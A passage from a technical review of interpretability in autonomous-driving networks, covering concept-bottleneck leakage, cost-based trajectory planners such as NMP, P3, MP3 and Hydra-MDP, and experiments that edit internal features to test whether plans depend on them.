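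Intermediate outputs can carry information beyond their labels even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took images of handwritten digits and removed every four and five. They trained a network to output the probabilities that a digit was a four or a five, froze it, and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The true answer to both concept questions is always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probabilities vary with how closely each image resembles a four or a five, which gives the second network some information about which digit it is.

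In another experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had room for only two. The true values of those two concepts gave a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its outputs for the two concepts also carried most of the information about the third that was needed to predict the label.

*DeepDriving* and CAL largely avoid this problem. Their training doesn't reward the network for sending the controller extra information, and the formulas use a distance only as a distance. These systems can still get the distance wrong, as happened with the tree shadows.

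### Preventing and detecting leakage

One fix is independent training, in which the planner learns from true values and receives the network's estimates only after training, so it can't learn to use anything else the estimates contain. In the x-ray test, independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those of models given the true finding. Independent training can reduce accuracy, however. On Koh and colleagues' bird photographs, it misclassified 24.0% of images, compared with 19.9% for joint training.

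Another repair is to pass on a yes or no instead of a probability. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that such "hard" models usually perform worse and can still leak through irrelevant concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues likewise found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digit images. For distances, the equivalent would be rounding, but if the gap in the earlier example were rounded to the nearest 5 metres, a change from 22.4 to 22.6 metres would raise the desired speed from 38 to 46 km/h.

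*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage directly by training models on shuffled concept labels, which no longer describe the images. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance. Hard models stayed at or near chance, but a "label-free" model, which needs no human concept labels, remained almost as accurate as before. When the researchers gave it the true value of every concept, its accuracy fell sharply, while the other models improved. An engineer could run the same test on a driving network by training it with distances from the wrong scenes. If the car still drove well, the distances could not explain its actions.

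A low leakage score does not by itself show that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, one model scored close to zero because it predicted the label from the image and hardly used its concepts. Leakage measures are valid only if the concepts are the only route from the image to the output, so an engineer has to check the network's connections first.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from still images. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) applies concept bottlenecks to driving and describes their use on sequences as relatively unexplored. A driving network has more opportunities for leakage than an image classifier, because a planner that receives many frames could also respond to how a value fluctuates between them.

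### What a strict list leaves out

If a bottleneck lets no other information through, the planner receives only the listed affordances. CAL's obstacle output covers a rectangle 4 metres wide that reaches 8.2 metres ahead. A child standing on the pavement 15 metres ahead is outside it, and none of the other five affordances covers pedestrians. Even if the network estimates every affordance correctly, the car drives past the child as it would on an empty street. It covers the 8.2 metres in 1.5 seconds at 20 km/h, the speed used in the comparison, and would cover them in 0.6 seconds at 50 km/h.

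Espinosa Zarlenga calls a list complete when

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0,$$

meaning that once the concepts $C$ are known, the input $X$ adds almost nothing about the right answer $Y$. Real lists, he argues, are rarely complete. In driving, the obvious response is to add whatever is missing, and Mehta's list does include pedestrians who are still approaching the road. But people have to choose each entry and find labels for it. Sun, Uwabeza Vianney and Cao (2019), in *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, describe the best choice as an open question. They picked seven road attributes, such as the number of lanes and the presence of a cycle lane, partly because they could label real street images with them from public map data. Some of those labels were wrong, for example where roadworks had changed the lanes.

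A segmentation map is a much richer interface. In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) trained one network to mark each pixel of a camera image as road or not road, and a second to choose a path from that map and a navigation command. The second network learned entirely in simulation. The researchers then put the system on a one-fifth-scale truck and tested it outdoors. It completed all 11 short road-following trials, while the best network that planned directly from images completed 27%. On three longer routes, it missed four of 23 turns at the first attempt and once got stuck on a kerb and had to be rescued.

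The map removes texture, lighting and weather, which probably explains why the policy worked on real roads. It also removes lane markings, signs and traffic lights, and shows another vehicle only as a gap in the road. The map is a weaker explanation than a list of affordances because, although it contains all the planner's information about the scene, it has 17,600 pixels, and a learned network determines which of them matter. Müller and colleagues also trained the planner on the imperfect maps that the first network produces, so that it could adapt to their errors. This is sensible, but the planner could also learn to use typical errors as a source of information, much as Mahinpei's second network did with the digit probabilities.

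The third option is to keep the list and add a channel of unlabelled features. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 extra features identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. Models of this kind often ignore corrections to their concepts, so training included an additional loss,

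$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_y(f(c, r),\, y)\big],$$

where $c$ is the set of true concepts, $r$ the extra features, $f$ the part of the model that predicts the label and $L_y$ the error in that label. With this loss, correcting a concept did improve the predictions. For each species, the five inputs with the largest weights were also nearly the same as in the strict model, with an average of 4.3 in common. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and without the loss the overlap was 2.0.

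Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and that even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions if its list is incomplete. The second claim is doubtful, because even when an incomplete list makes a strict model's prediction wrong, the list still contains everything the prediction depended on. With the extra channel, looking at the five largest weights reveals little about the combined effect of 500 others, and the jump in accuracy suggests that this effect is large. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) takes the more cautious view that such channels make a model less interpretable, and proposes a training penalty for relying on them.

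The same trade-off exists in driving networks, as the PARA-Drive comparison of readable boxes with queries showed. The additional loss might make a planner with both kinds of input respond more to the readable values. But it replaces predicted values with true ones, so it changes nothing in scenes where the two are already equal. The toy network's reported gap was always correct, so the loss would have had no effect, and the planner that relied on recent braking would have continued to ignore the gap.

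## Costs and scores that select the trajectory

Some planners assign a cost to each trajectory the car could take and choose the one with the lowest cost. These costs determine the action directly, whereas an affordance describes the road and a controller still has to turn it into an action. Planners that work this way therefore have a stronger claim than most to show why the car did what it did, though the strength of that claim depends on how the network computes the costs and what affects them.

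### The Neural Motion Planner

Researchers at Uber and the University of Toronto first presented the Neural Motion Planner (NMP) in 2019. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* describes how it gets from sensor readings to a trajectory:

1. The network receives ten successive LiDAR sweeps and a detailed road map. It arranges both on a top-down grid of 20-centimetre cells that reaches 70 metres ahead and behind and 40 metres to each side.
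2. A backbone turns this grid into features.
3. One branch reads the features and draws a box around each vehicle, with forecasts of where the vehicle will be over the next three seconds.
4. Another branch reads the same features and produces the cost volume, which has one grid of costs for each future moment.
5. A sampler proposes trajectories that the car could physically follow. Each combines a shape (a straight line, an arc, or a curve that tightens steadily) with a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 metres per second squared.
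6. The planner looks up the cost of the cell that the car would occupy at each moment, adds up the costs along each trajectory and picks the lowest total.

The last step is

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s} \sum_t c^t(s^t),$$

where $s^t$ is the car's position at time $t$ on trajectory $s$, and $c^t$ is the grid of costs for that time.

The boxes come from a side branch, so they don't affect which trajectory is chosen. They also cover only vehicles, because the dataset has no boxes for other road users. A pedestrian would never appear among the detections, but could still raise the costs if the network had learned from human drivers to keep away from pedestrians.

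### Learning costs that have no labels

Nobody can say what the correct cost of a patch of road is, so the cost volume has no labels of its own. Training compares trajectories instead. It takes the human driver's trajectory as the good example, samples many others as bad examples, and applies a max-margin loss, which requires the good example to be cheaper than the bad ones by a set amount. For one recorded moment the loss is

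$$L_{\text{plan}} = \max_i \sum_t \big[\hat c^{\,t} - c_i^{\,t} + d_i^{\,t} + \gamma_i^{\,t}\big]_+ .$$

Here $\hat c^{\,t}$ is the cost of the human's position at time $t$, and $c_i^{\,t}$ is the cost of the $i$-th alternative's position at that time. The required margin is the distance $d_i^{\,t}$ between the two positions plus a fixed penalty $\gamma_i^{\,t}$ if the alternative breaks a traffic rule at that time, for example by hitting another vehicle. The bracket with the plus sign replaces negative values with zero.

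Suppose the human's position has a cost of 2, and an alternative three metres away has a cost of 6 but runs into a parked car. With an illustrative collision penalty of 10, that moment adds $2 - 6 + 3 + 10 = 9$ to the loss. Training lowers the first cost and raises the second until the second is higher by at least 13, after which the moment adds nothing. Each training step uses only the alternative with the largest total loss.

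This loss determines only the differences between costs. Adding 50 to every cell at a given time would change neither the loss nor the chosen trajectory, so the developers clip all costs to between −1,000 and 1,000 to stop them drifting. A cost of 9 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular probability of a crash. The loss also never directly corrects a cell that lies on neither the human's trajectory nor a sampled alternative, so the colours in some parts of a displayed cost map may mean very little.

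In tests with different training losses, the rule penalty reduced collisions far more than the detection and forecasting losses did. With the planning loss alone and no rule penalty, 1.42% of plans collided with another vehicle within three seconds. Adding the detection and forecasting losses lowered the rate to 1.40%, and adding the rule penalty as well lowered it to 0.78%. The penalty uses the recorded positions of other vehicles, so most of the measured benefit of this position information came through the planning loss rather than the detection branch.

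The researchers also tried a hand-made cost map, which did use the network's detections and forecasts. Cells on the road cost 0, cells inside a detected box cost 255 and all others cost 100. A cost of 255 could therefore be traced to a box, but plans made with the map collided in 2.21% of cases, nearly three times as often as plans made with the learned costs.

### Three candidates and a van

Suppose a van is pulling out of a side road and the sampler proposes three trajectories: keeping the current speed, slowing down and stopping. The network assigns these illustrative costs:

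| Candidate | At 1 s | At 2 s | At 3 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Slow down | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Stop | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The car slows down. An engineer can now edit the cost map and add up the totals again, without running the network:

| Edit to the cost map | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7 | 10 | Slow down |
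| Add 4 to every cell at 2 s | 16 | 11 | 14 | Slow down |
| Raise the 9 to 90 | 93 | 7 | 10 | Slow down |
| Lower the 9 to 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | Slow down |
| Lower the 9 to 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 | Keep speed |
| Raise the 4 to 8 | 12 | 11 | 10 | Stop |
| Change a cell that no candidate crosses | 12 | 7 | 10 | Slow down |

An edit matters only if it changes which candidate trajectory has the lowest total cost. The edit that stands out most on a display, from 9 to 90, makes no difference, while a change of 4 elsewhere makes the car stop.

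The table also shows that a cost explains a choice only in comparison with another option. The car slowed instead of keeping its speed because of the cell with a cost of 9, which is presumably where the van would have been. That cell doesn't explain why the car slowed instead of stopping, since neither of those trajectories crosses it. The cost of stopping was one point higher at each of the three moments, and the map doesn't show why. The cause might be traffic behind the car, or that human drivers rarely stop completely for a van that is pulling out.

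### P3 and MP3

Sadat and colleagues criticized NMP because its planner might ignore the detections and forecasts. In their own planner, P3, the forecast is part of the cost. The network predicts occupancy every half second for the next five seconds, with separate maps for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It divides vehicles further, for instance into oncoming and stationary ones, and has extra maps for road users who may be hidden from view. The safety cost of a trajectory $\tau$ is

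$$f_o(\tau) = \sum_t \sum_c \Big( a_c\, P_{c,t} + b_c\, v_t\, P^{+}_{c,t} \Big),$$

where $P_{c,t}$ is the highest predicted occupancy by class $c$ in any cell that the car would cover at time $t$, and $P^{+}_{c,t}$ is the same quantity for a car widened by a safety margin. The second term also grows with the car's speed $v_t$. Training sets the weights $a_c$ and $b_c$. Other costs, for comfort, traffic rules and progress, depend on the trajectory, the map and the route.

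Suppose a pedestrian's predicted occupancy in the car's path is 0.3 at one moment, with illustrative weights of 10 on occupancy and 1 on occupancy times speed. Passing at 8 metres per second costs $3 + 2.4 = 5.4$, and passing at 3 metres per second costs $3 + 0.9 = 3.9$. If going slower adds 1 for lost progress, the slow trajectory is selected because its total is 4.9, compared with 5.4 for the fast one. If the forecast is lowered to 0.1, the fast trajectory costs 1.8 and the slow one 2.3, so the car keeps its speed. In NMP, the equivalent edit to a displayed forecast would have no effect.

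UniAD's occupancy correction adjusts a trajectory that a learned planner has already produced, whereas P3 uses its occupancy maps to help choose the trajectory. These maps are also the planner's only source of information about other road users, since its other inputs describe only the road, the traffic lights, the route and the car's own motion. The training method keeps every weight above zero, so higher predicted occupancy can never lower a trajectory's cost, which a free-form cost volume does not guarantee.

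One remaining weakness is that the planning loss can alter the occupancy maps during training. It could in principle raise the predicted occupancy wherever human drivers tend to slow down, whether or not anyone is there. Sadat and colleagues gave the planning loss a thousandth of the weight of the occupancy loss, which probably limits the distortion.

*MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) introduces a planner that is trained in two stages. The network first learns to predict occupancy, the likely route and a map of the road, so that the car can drive without a detailed stored map. The researchers then freeze the parts that make these predictions and train only the weights that combine the costs. They did this because training was more stable, but it also removes the risk that the planning loss will distort the forecasts.

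MP3 can also show where a forecast came from. It predicts the present occupancy and how each occupied cell will move, and computes later occupancy from the two:

$$p(O_{t+1,i}) = 1 - \prod_j \big(1 - p(F_{j \to i})\big),$$

where $p(F_{j \to i})$ is the probability that whatever occupies cell $j$ moves into cell $i$. If one car has a 0.5 chance of entering a cell and another a 0.2 chance, the cell's predicted occupancy is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. An engineer who finds that this cell ruled out a trajectory can trace the cost back to the two cars.

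Both planners did much better than NMP in their developers' tests. Within five seconds, 1.78% of P3's plans collided, against 5.22% of NMP's. In 164 difficult closed-loop simulations, MP3 drove without a collision or other serious error in 74% of cases and NMP in 23%. These results don't isolate the benefit of putting forecasts into the cost. P3 also checks the whole area the car would cover, while NMP checks only the cell at its centre, and Sadat and colleagues thought this might have helped. MP3 follows a navigation command, which the original NMP does not receive. A version of NMP with the command left the route less often but succeeded in only 21% of cases.

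Sadat and colleagues made a closer comparison in simulated scenes where one or two badly driven vehicles emerge from behind an obstruction. P3 collided in 9.8% of runs, and a version that scored trajectories against a predicted path for each detected object collided in 18.5%. The detector in that version discards objects below a confidence threshold, whereas an occupancy map can still pass the planner an occupancy probability of 0.1.

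These findings seem to conflict with PARA-Drive's, where planners drove worse when given readable outputs than when given the queries those outputs are decoded from. This is possibly because PARA-Drive's planner had to learn how an occupancy map should affect driving, while P3 and MP3 use a formula for this.

*QuAD* (2024), a later planner from the same line of work, computes occupancy only at the points relevant to each candidate trajectory. Those points show which parts of the forecast entered each candidate's cost, whereas a complete occupancy map also includes parts that no candidate came near.

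### Scores for collision, road edge and progress

More recent planners often replace the single cost with several named scores. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which won the NAVSIM challenge, starts from a fixed set of up to 8,192 trajectories, obtained by clustering 700,000 recorded ones. For every training scene, a simulator scored each trajectory for at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress, using the true positions of road users and road edges. The network has a separate head for each criterion and learns to predict the simulator's scores from sensor data alone. Another head predicts how closely a trajectory resembles what the human driver did.

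The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest combined cost,

$$-\Big(w_1 \log S^{\text{im}} + w_2 \log S^{\text{NC}} + w_3 \log S^{\text{DAC}} + w_4 \log\big(5S^{\text{TTC}} + 2S^{\text{C}} + 5S^{\text{EP}}\big)\Big),$$

where the scores are for imitation (im), no at-fault collision (NC), drivable area (DAC), time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). The logarithms make the first three scores work almost like vetoes, because the cost grows without limit as any of them approaches zero.

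The weights can determine which trajectory is selected. In this example, $w_4$ is 1, and the two trajectories have equal imitation and drivable-area scores, so those terms don't affect the choice.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Time to collision | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Comfort | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Progress | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Cost with $w_2 = 0.5$ | −2.27 | −2.22 |
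| Cost with $w_2 = 1$ | −2.19 | −2.21 |

The car drives fast with the first weight and slowly with the second, although the network's predictions are the same. Both weights are within the range Li and colleagues report using. In their experiments, tuning the weights raised the share of plans that stayed in the drivable area from 91.7% to 96.1% and the overall score from 83.0 to 85.7.

The imitation score has the smallest weight, between 0.01 and 0.1, but it can still decide which trajectory is chosen. It is a probability spread over thousands of trajectories, so it varies over a huge range. If one trajectory has an imitation score of 0.1 and another 0.000001, a weight of 0.05 puts their costs 0.58 apart. In the example above, the collision scores create a difference of only 0.15, even though their weight is higher. An engineer who looked only at the safety scores could miss what decided the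 choice. A high imitation score means only that a human would probably have driven that way.

Hydra-MDP also has heads that detect objects and map the road, but its scores do not depend on their outputs. A display of those outputs could show an empty road while the collision score rules out driving ahead, or the reverse. Li and colleagues chose this design because it performed better. They tested a similar planner without the named scores, and checking its candidates against the predicted objects and map raised its overall score only from 79.7 to 79.9. Hydra-MDP scored 82.6 with the same number of candidates.

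The list of criteria, like a list of affordances, can be incomplete. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Hydra-MDP++* that planned trajectories still broke traffic rules, strayed from the lane centre or swung from side to side between frames. None of the original scores fully covered these faults, so the researchers added criteria for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency over time.

### DrivoR's adjustable scores

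*Driving on Registers*, by Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, describes DrivoR, a planner that generates 64 trajectories for each scene instead of using a fixed set. A separate part of the network then predicts six scores for each trajectory. This scorer receives the finished trajectory and a compressed summary of the camera images, but none of the internal features that produced the trajectory.

Separating the layers that propose trajectories from those that score them improved the driving. On a validation set from the first version of NAVSIM, a network that used the same layers for both reached 84.7, and one with separate layers reached 86.8. The result rose to 90.0 when the scorer also received only the finished trajectory and its loss could no longer influence the proposals. Predicting one overall score instead of six lowered the result to 88.2, so in this case the more readable design, with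 six scores, also drove better.

Kirby and colleagues found that the part that proposes trajectories attends mainly to the front camera, even for left turns. The part that scores them attends more to the left or rear camera when a trajectory turns sharply or risks a collision. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reasons for proposing a trajectory differ from the reasons for selecting it.

For the second version of NAVSIM, the researchers tuned the weights to favour safety. The resulting car scored higher on safety and comfort and made less progress, as a user would expect from the names of the scores. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because they tuned the weights on only seven scenes. The comparison may also reflect different training, because they trained for 25 rounds for the first version of the benchmark and 10 for the second.

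### Speed scores and a missing traffic-light colour

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* provides cleaner evidence from closed-loop driving. Its planner, CLAP-AD, replaces the planning part of an existing network. It learns the path by imitation, then scores seven speeds along it, from 0 to 12 metres per second, for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs. A speed is acceptable if all three scores exceed a threshold.

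The training labels for red lights and stop signs are calculated from the deceleration needed to stop in time, $a = v^2 / 2d$, where $d$ is the distance to the stop line. A speed scores 1 if the required deceleration is at most 2.5 m/s² and 0 if it is 4 m/s² or more, and the score falls linearly in between. At 15 metres from a red light, a speed of 8.5 m/s requires a deceleration of 2.4 m/s² and scores 1, 10 m/s requires 3.3 m/s² and scores 0.44, and 12 m/s requires 4.8 m/s² and scores 0. If the other scores are high, a planner that takes the fastest speed scoring above 0.3 drives at 10 m/s, while one that takes the middle of the speeds scoring above 0.5 drives at 5 m/s.

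The researchers varied this rule on the 220 Bench2Drive routes without retraining the network. The table gives the results with UniAD as the underlying network. Efficiency is the car's speed as a percentage of the surrounding traffic's speed.

| Threshold | Speed chosen | Efficiency | Driving Score | Success Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Middle | 173.55 | 73.57 | 47.94 |
| 0.3 | Middle | 176.03 | 74.29 | 49.09 |
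| 0.3 | Fastest | 252.84 | 69.53 | 40.45 |

Selecting the fastest acceptable speed made the car drive much faster but less well. With VAD as the underlying network, the same change raised Efficiency from 179 to 251 and barely affected the Driving Score. In both cases, the scores and the selection rule determined how fast the car went, rather than a fixed habit learned from human drivers.

The separate scores also helped the researchers find a fault in UniAD. One criterion kept receiving low scores, and they traced the problem to perception. UniAD detected traffic lights reliably but did not distinguish their colours, because its training had never required it to. The researchers added training on the colour of each light and whether it applied to the car, along with a small classifier that supplies the same kind of information. With a single overall cost, it would have been harder to tell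 which kind of information was missing.

A calculation suggests how such a gap produces low scores. Suppose that a speed deserves a score of 0 at a red light and 1 at a green one, and that six in ten lights in the training data are red. A head that cannot tell the colours apart minimizes its loss by predicting 0.4 every time. If three in ten were red, it would predict 0.7, and the planner would accept that speed at every red light. Either way, the display would label the score "traffic light", even though the score did not depend on the light's colour.

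### From a cost back to its cause

Zablocki and colleagues say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases led to different decisions. If the factors are costs, an engineer can answer the second question exactly for all of these planners by changing a cost and repeating the selection. If the factor is a pedestrian, however, the answer depends on how the network computed the cost.

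In NMP, that computation is a network of many layers with no readable step between the sensors and the cost. P3 and MP3 add a readable step, so an engineer can attribute a trajectory's high cost to a predicted pedestrian. As with CAL's affordances, the step from the sensors to that prediction is still unreadable. Named scores explain more than NMP's cost but less than the predictions in P3 and MP3. They narrow down the kind of problem, but a low collision score does not show which road user caused it.

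The costs also don't show which options the planner never considered. To stop within eight metres from 10 metres per second, a car has to brake at 6.25 metres per second squared. NMP's sampler never proposes braking harder than 5, so the car would not stop in time even if the cost volume gave stopping the lowest cost by far. MP3 takes its candidates from recorded expert driving that began at a similar speed, acceleration and curvature, so they may not include an emergency manoeuvre that no expert performed from that state. The number of candidates can have a large effect. DrivoR scored 80.1 with one proposed trajectory and 90.0 with 64. In CLAP-AD, the scores apply only to speed and the path comes from imitation, so if the car steers towards the kerb, the scores don't explain why.

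### Whether a collision score responds to collision risk

A score's name can be broader than its definition. CLAP-AD's training labels for collisions measure how close the car would come to other road users over the next one or two seconds in simulation. A gap of more than a metre counts as completely safe. The labels leave out static objects, on the assumption that the predicted path already avoids them, so a car heading for a construction barrier could get a perfect collision score. Hydra-MDP's collision score covers four seconds but counts only collisions that would be the car's fault.

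Even when a score is well defined, the head that predicts it may learn to rely on something that usually accompanies the risk, such as speed. Fast trajectories collide more often than slow ones, and Hydra-MDP's heads receive the car's speed and recent motion along with the scene. A head could get a fairly low loss by scoring fast trajectories near junctions poorly, whether or not another car was there.

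The driving results for CLAP-AD fit either interpretation. In the second version of NAVSIM, the researchers used only the collision score. In the stage that starts from unfamiliar positions, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 79.9 to 90.3, but the score for progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8. The planner may have recognized dangerous situations better or driven more slowly everywhere. On Bench2Drive, adding CLAP-AD to TFv6, a stronger network than UniAD or VAD, lowered success in emergency braking scenarios from 92% to 75%, so an explicit collision score did not guarantee better reactions to sudden danger.

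The paper's example scenes differ in too many ways to show what the collision head responds to. In one, pedestrians cross at a red light and the collision head gives higher speeds low scores. In another, the light is green, nobody is in the way and every speed scores well. A better test would use the first scene twice, once as recorded and once with the pedestrians erased from the images but the red light and the car's speed unchanged. If the collision scores for higher speeds stayed low, the head would be responding to something other than the pedestrians.

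## Changing internal quantities to see whether the plan changes

To test whether a car's plan depends on a single internal quantity, researchers change that quantity inside the network, hold the rest fixed, run the remaining layers and compare the new plan with the old one. Erasing a pedestrian from the camera images can show that the plan depends on that pedestrian, but not which internal quantity carried the information, because the erasure may change the detection box, the occupancy map, the collision score and many unlabelled features together.

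### Where the edit has to go

Suppose the planner computes its trajectory as $\tau = f(h)$ from the shared features $h$. An intervention adds a change $v$ to the features, and its effect is

$$E(v) = \lVert f(h + v) - f(h) \rVert.$$

A side branch's output does not appear in this formula, so editing it tests nothing. The engineer has to edit $h$ instead, before the paths to the head and the planner separate. The head then provides a check on the edit. If the display now shows the pedestrian in the road, the edit has changed the position that the head decodes, and the engineer can see whether the plan changed too.

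A linear probe offers a natural choice of $v$. If the probe reads the gap to the car ahead as $\hat g = a^\top h$, the smallest change that alters its reading by $\Delta$ is

$$v = \frac{\Delta\, a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

For example, a probe might estimate the gap from two features, with weights $(3, 4)$. To shorten the estimated gap by 10 metres, the engineer adds $-10\,(3,4)/25 = (-1.2, -1.6)$ to the features. A planner whose braking weights are $(-0.3, -0.4)$ then brakes harder by $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ metre per second squared. A planner with weights $(0.4, -0.3)$ does not change its braking, because $-0.48 + 0.48 = 0$. A display that used the probe's estimate would show the same shorter gap in both cars.

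An unchanged plan is weaker evidence in a full-sized network, because the features may hold a second copy of the gap that the edit didn't change, as in Jiang's experiments.

### Moving another car's predicted position

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes edits of this kind in three driving models. One learned by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for reaching its goal safely in simulation. The third, SMART, is a published model that predicts the paths of many vehicles, so the paper treats one vehicle as the car under test and its nearest neighbour as the other vehicle. All three models take numbers describing the vehicles and the road as input, not camera images, so the experiments leave out the step from images to features.

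The researchers first trained linear probes to predict where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They divided a 100-by-100-metre square around the car into 64 cells, and each probe had to pick the right one. For the imitation policy, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed below 10%. A similar probe for the car's own future position scored above 50%.

Even a low probe score can reflect information that was already easy to read from the input, so Jeon and colleagues also trained linear probes on the raw input. For the imitation policy, trained on 80,000 scenes, probes on the policy's features scored 6.1 points higher than probes on the raw input when predicting one second ahead, and 1.6 points higher at four seconds. For the reinforcement learning policy, trained on 10,000 scenes, they scored 5.6 points higher at one second but 0.8 points lower at four.

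The probes also suggested that some collisions happened because a clear signal for the nearby vehicle came too late. Four, three and two seconds before a collision, the imitation policy's signal for a vehicle close to the car was weak and spread out. It became concentrated only in the last second. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds to stop, even when braking at 8 metres per second squared. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to analyse.

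Late recognition would explain a crash only if the policy would have acted on an earlier prediction. To test this, Jeon and colleagues changed the early features of one other vehicle, a vector $g_o$ of 128 numbers, and left the features of every other vehicle alone:

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_l^{s}.$$

Here $w_l^{s}$ is the probe's weight vector for cell $l$ at future time $s$, $S$ is the set of future times and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They then ran the later layers and used another probe to read the car's own planned positions.

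Some edits changed a prediction in a way that should also change the plan, such as putting the other vehicle in the car's path. Others corrected a mistaken prediction. The table shows how many cases Jeon and colleagues counted as successes.

| Model | Altered prediction | Corrected prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
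| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

Correcting the prediction improved the plan in 20 of 34 cases, so the plan often depends on the features that encode other vehicles' movements. The dependence varied with the manoeuvre. When the edit required it, the imitation policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. In some scenes, the plan was roughly right although the prediction was wrong, which suggests that the policy did not need an accurate prediction there.

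The car never drove the edited plans. The imitation and reinforcement learning policies output only the next action, so their "plan" is a probe's reading of the features. An edit could change that reading without changing the action.

The cells are also large, at 12.5 metres across. Moving the planned position by a full cell over one second takes a 45 km/h change in average speed. Moderate braking could therefore leave the position in the same cell, while a tiny change could push a position near a boundary into the next one.

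The most serious gap is in the controls. Jeon and colleagues show a few cases in which they moved the other vehicle to a random cell instead of the correct one. The plan did not change in one case and became a zigzag in another. Without a success rate for random edits across all the scenes, it is hard to know how many of the 113 successes depended on the content of the prediction.

### Deleting one road user at a time

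Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive's planner, which does use cameras. SparseDrive keeps a query for each detected object, and its planner attends to the 50 most confident detections. The researchers set one object's features to zero, reran only the planning part and measured how far the trajectory moved relative to the original. They did this for 4,016 queries in 81 frames.

They also needed a standard for which deletions ought to matter. For each object they calculated

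$$\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, T) \cdot \omega,$$

where $c$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi$ measures overlap with the car's corridor, $T$ rises as a collision gets closer in time and $\omega$ is a weight for the type of object. An object counted as relevant if $\rho$ was at least 0.6 and irrelevant if it was below 0.2.

Deleting a relevant object changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and deleting an irrelevant one by 0.5%, a ratio of about 9.5 before rounding. This is much better evidence that a planner uses its detections than an accurate display of them would be. Yet deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant object.

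That comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame had about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of many small effects will usually be well above the typical one. A comparison with the most influential relevant object in the same frame would be fairer. Still, nothing else changed between the runs, so these objects did influence the plan.

It is harder to judge whether they should have done so. A pedestrian standing still at the kerb, three metres from the centre of the lane, would get a low score because the corridor extends only two metres to each side. A planner that slowed down for this pedestrian would then appear to rely on something irrelevant. The score also falls as the detector's confidence falls, so a car directly ahead that is detected with low confidence may not count as relevant.

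Guo and colleagues tested their method on 400 artificial scenes with a simulated planner that they had programmed to brake for mailboxes. On a scale from 0 to 1, mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for vehicles in the car's path or about to enter it. Selecting the most influential objects therefore found most of the false causes but also many real ones, with a precision of 34%. Adding the physical score raised precision to 95%. Deleting an object can show that the plan depends on it, but an engineer needs some outside standard to judge whether the plan should depend on that object.

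### Noise in VAD's agent and map features

Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images and found that it relied very little on its cameras. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller version, VAD-tiny, by adding random noise to the queries that describe either other road users or the map, then measuring the plans on nuScenes.

| Measure | No noise | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.7 | Strength 0.9 |
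|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 error with agent noise (m) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| L2 error with map noise (m) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 2.35 |
| Collisions with agent noise (%) | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| Collisions with map noise (%) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 2.37 |

Adding the strongest noise to the agent queries raised the L2 error by about a third and more than quadrupled the collision rate. Halving the car's reported speed raised the L2 error more, to 3.80 metres, but the collision rate less, to 0.99%. VAD-tiny's planner seems to base its trajectory mostly on the car's reported speed and to use the agent queries mainly to avoid collisions.

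The noise changes everything in a query at once, including position, speed and type, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these the planner needs. Agent queries may also hold information about the road, as the PARA-Drive comparisons suggested for map queries.

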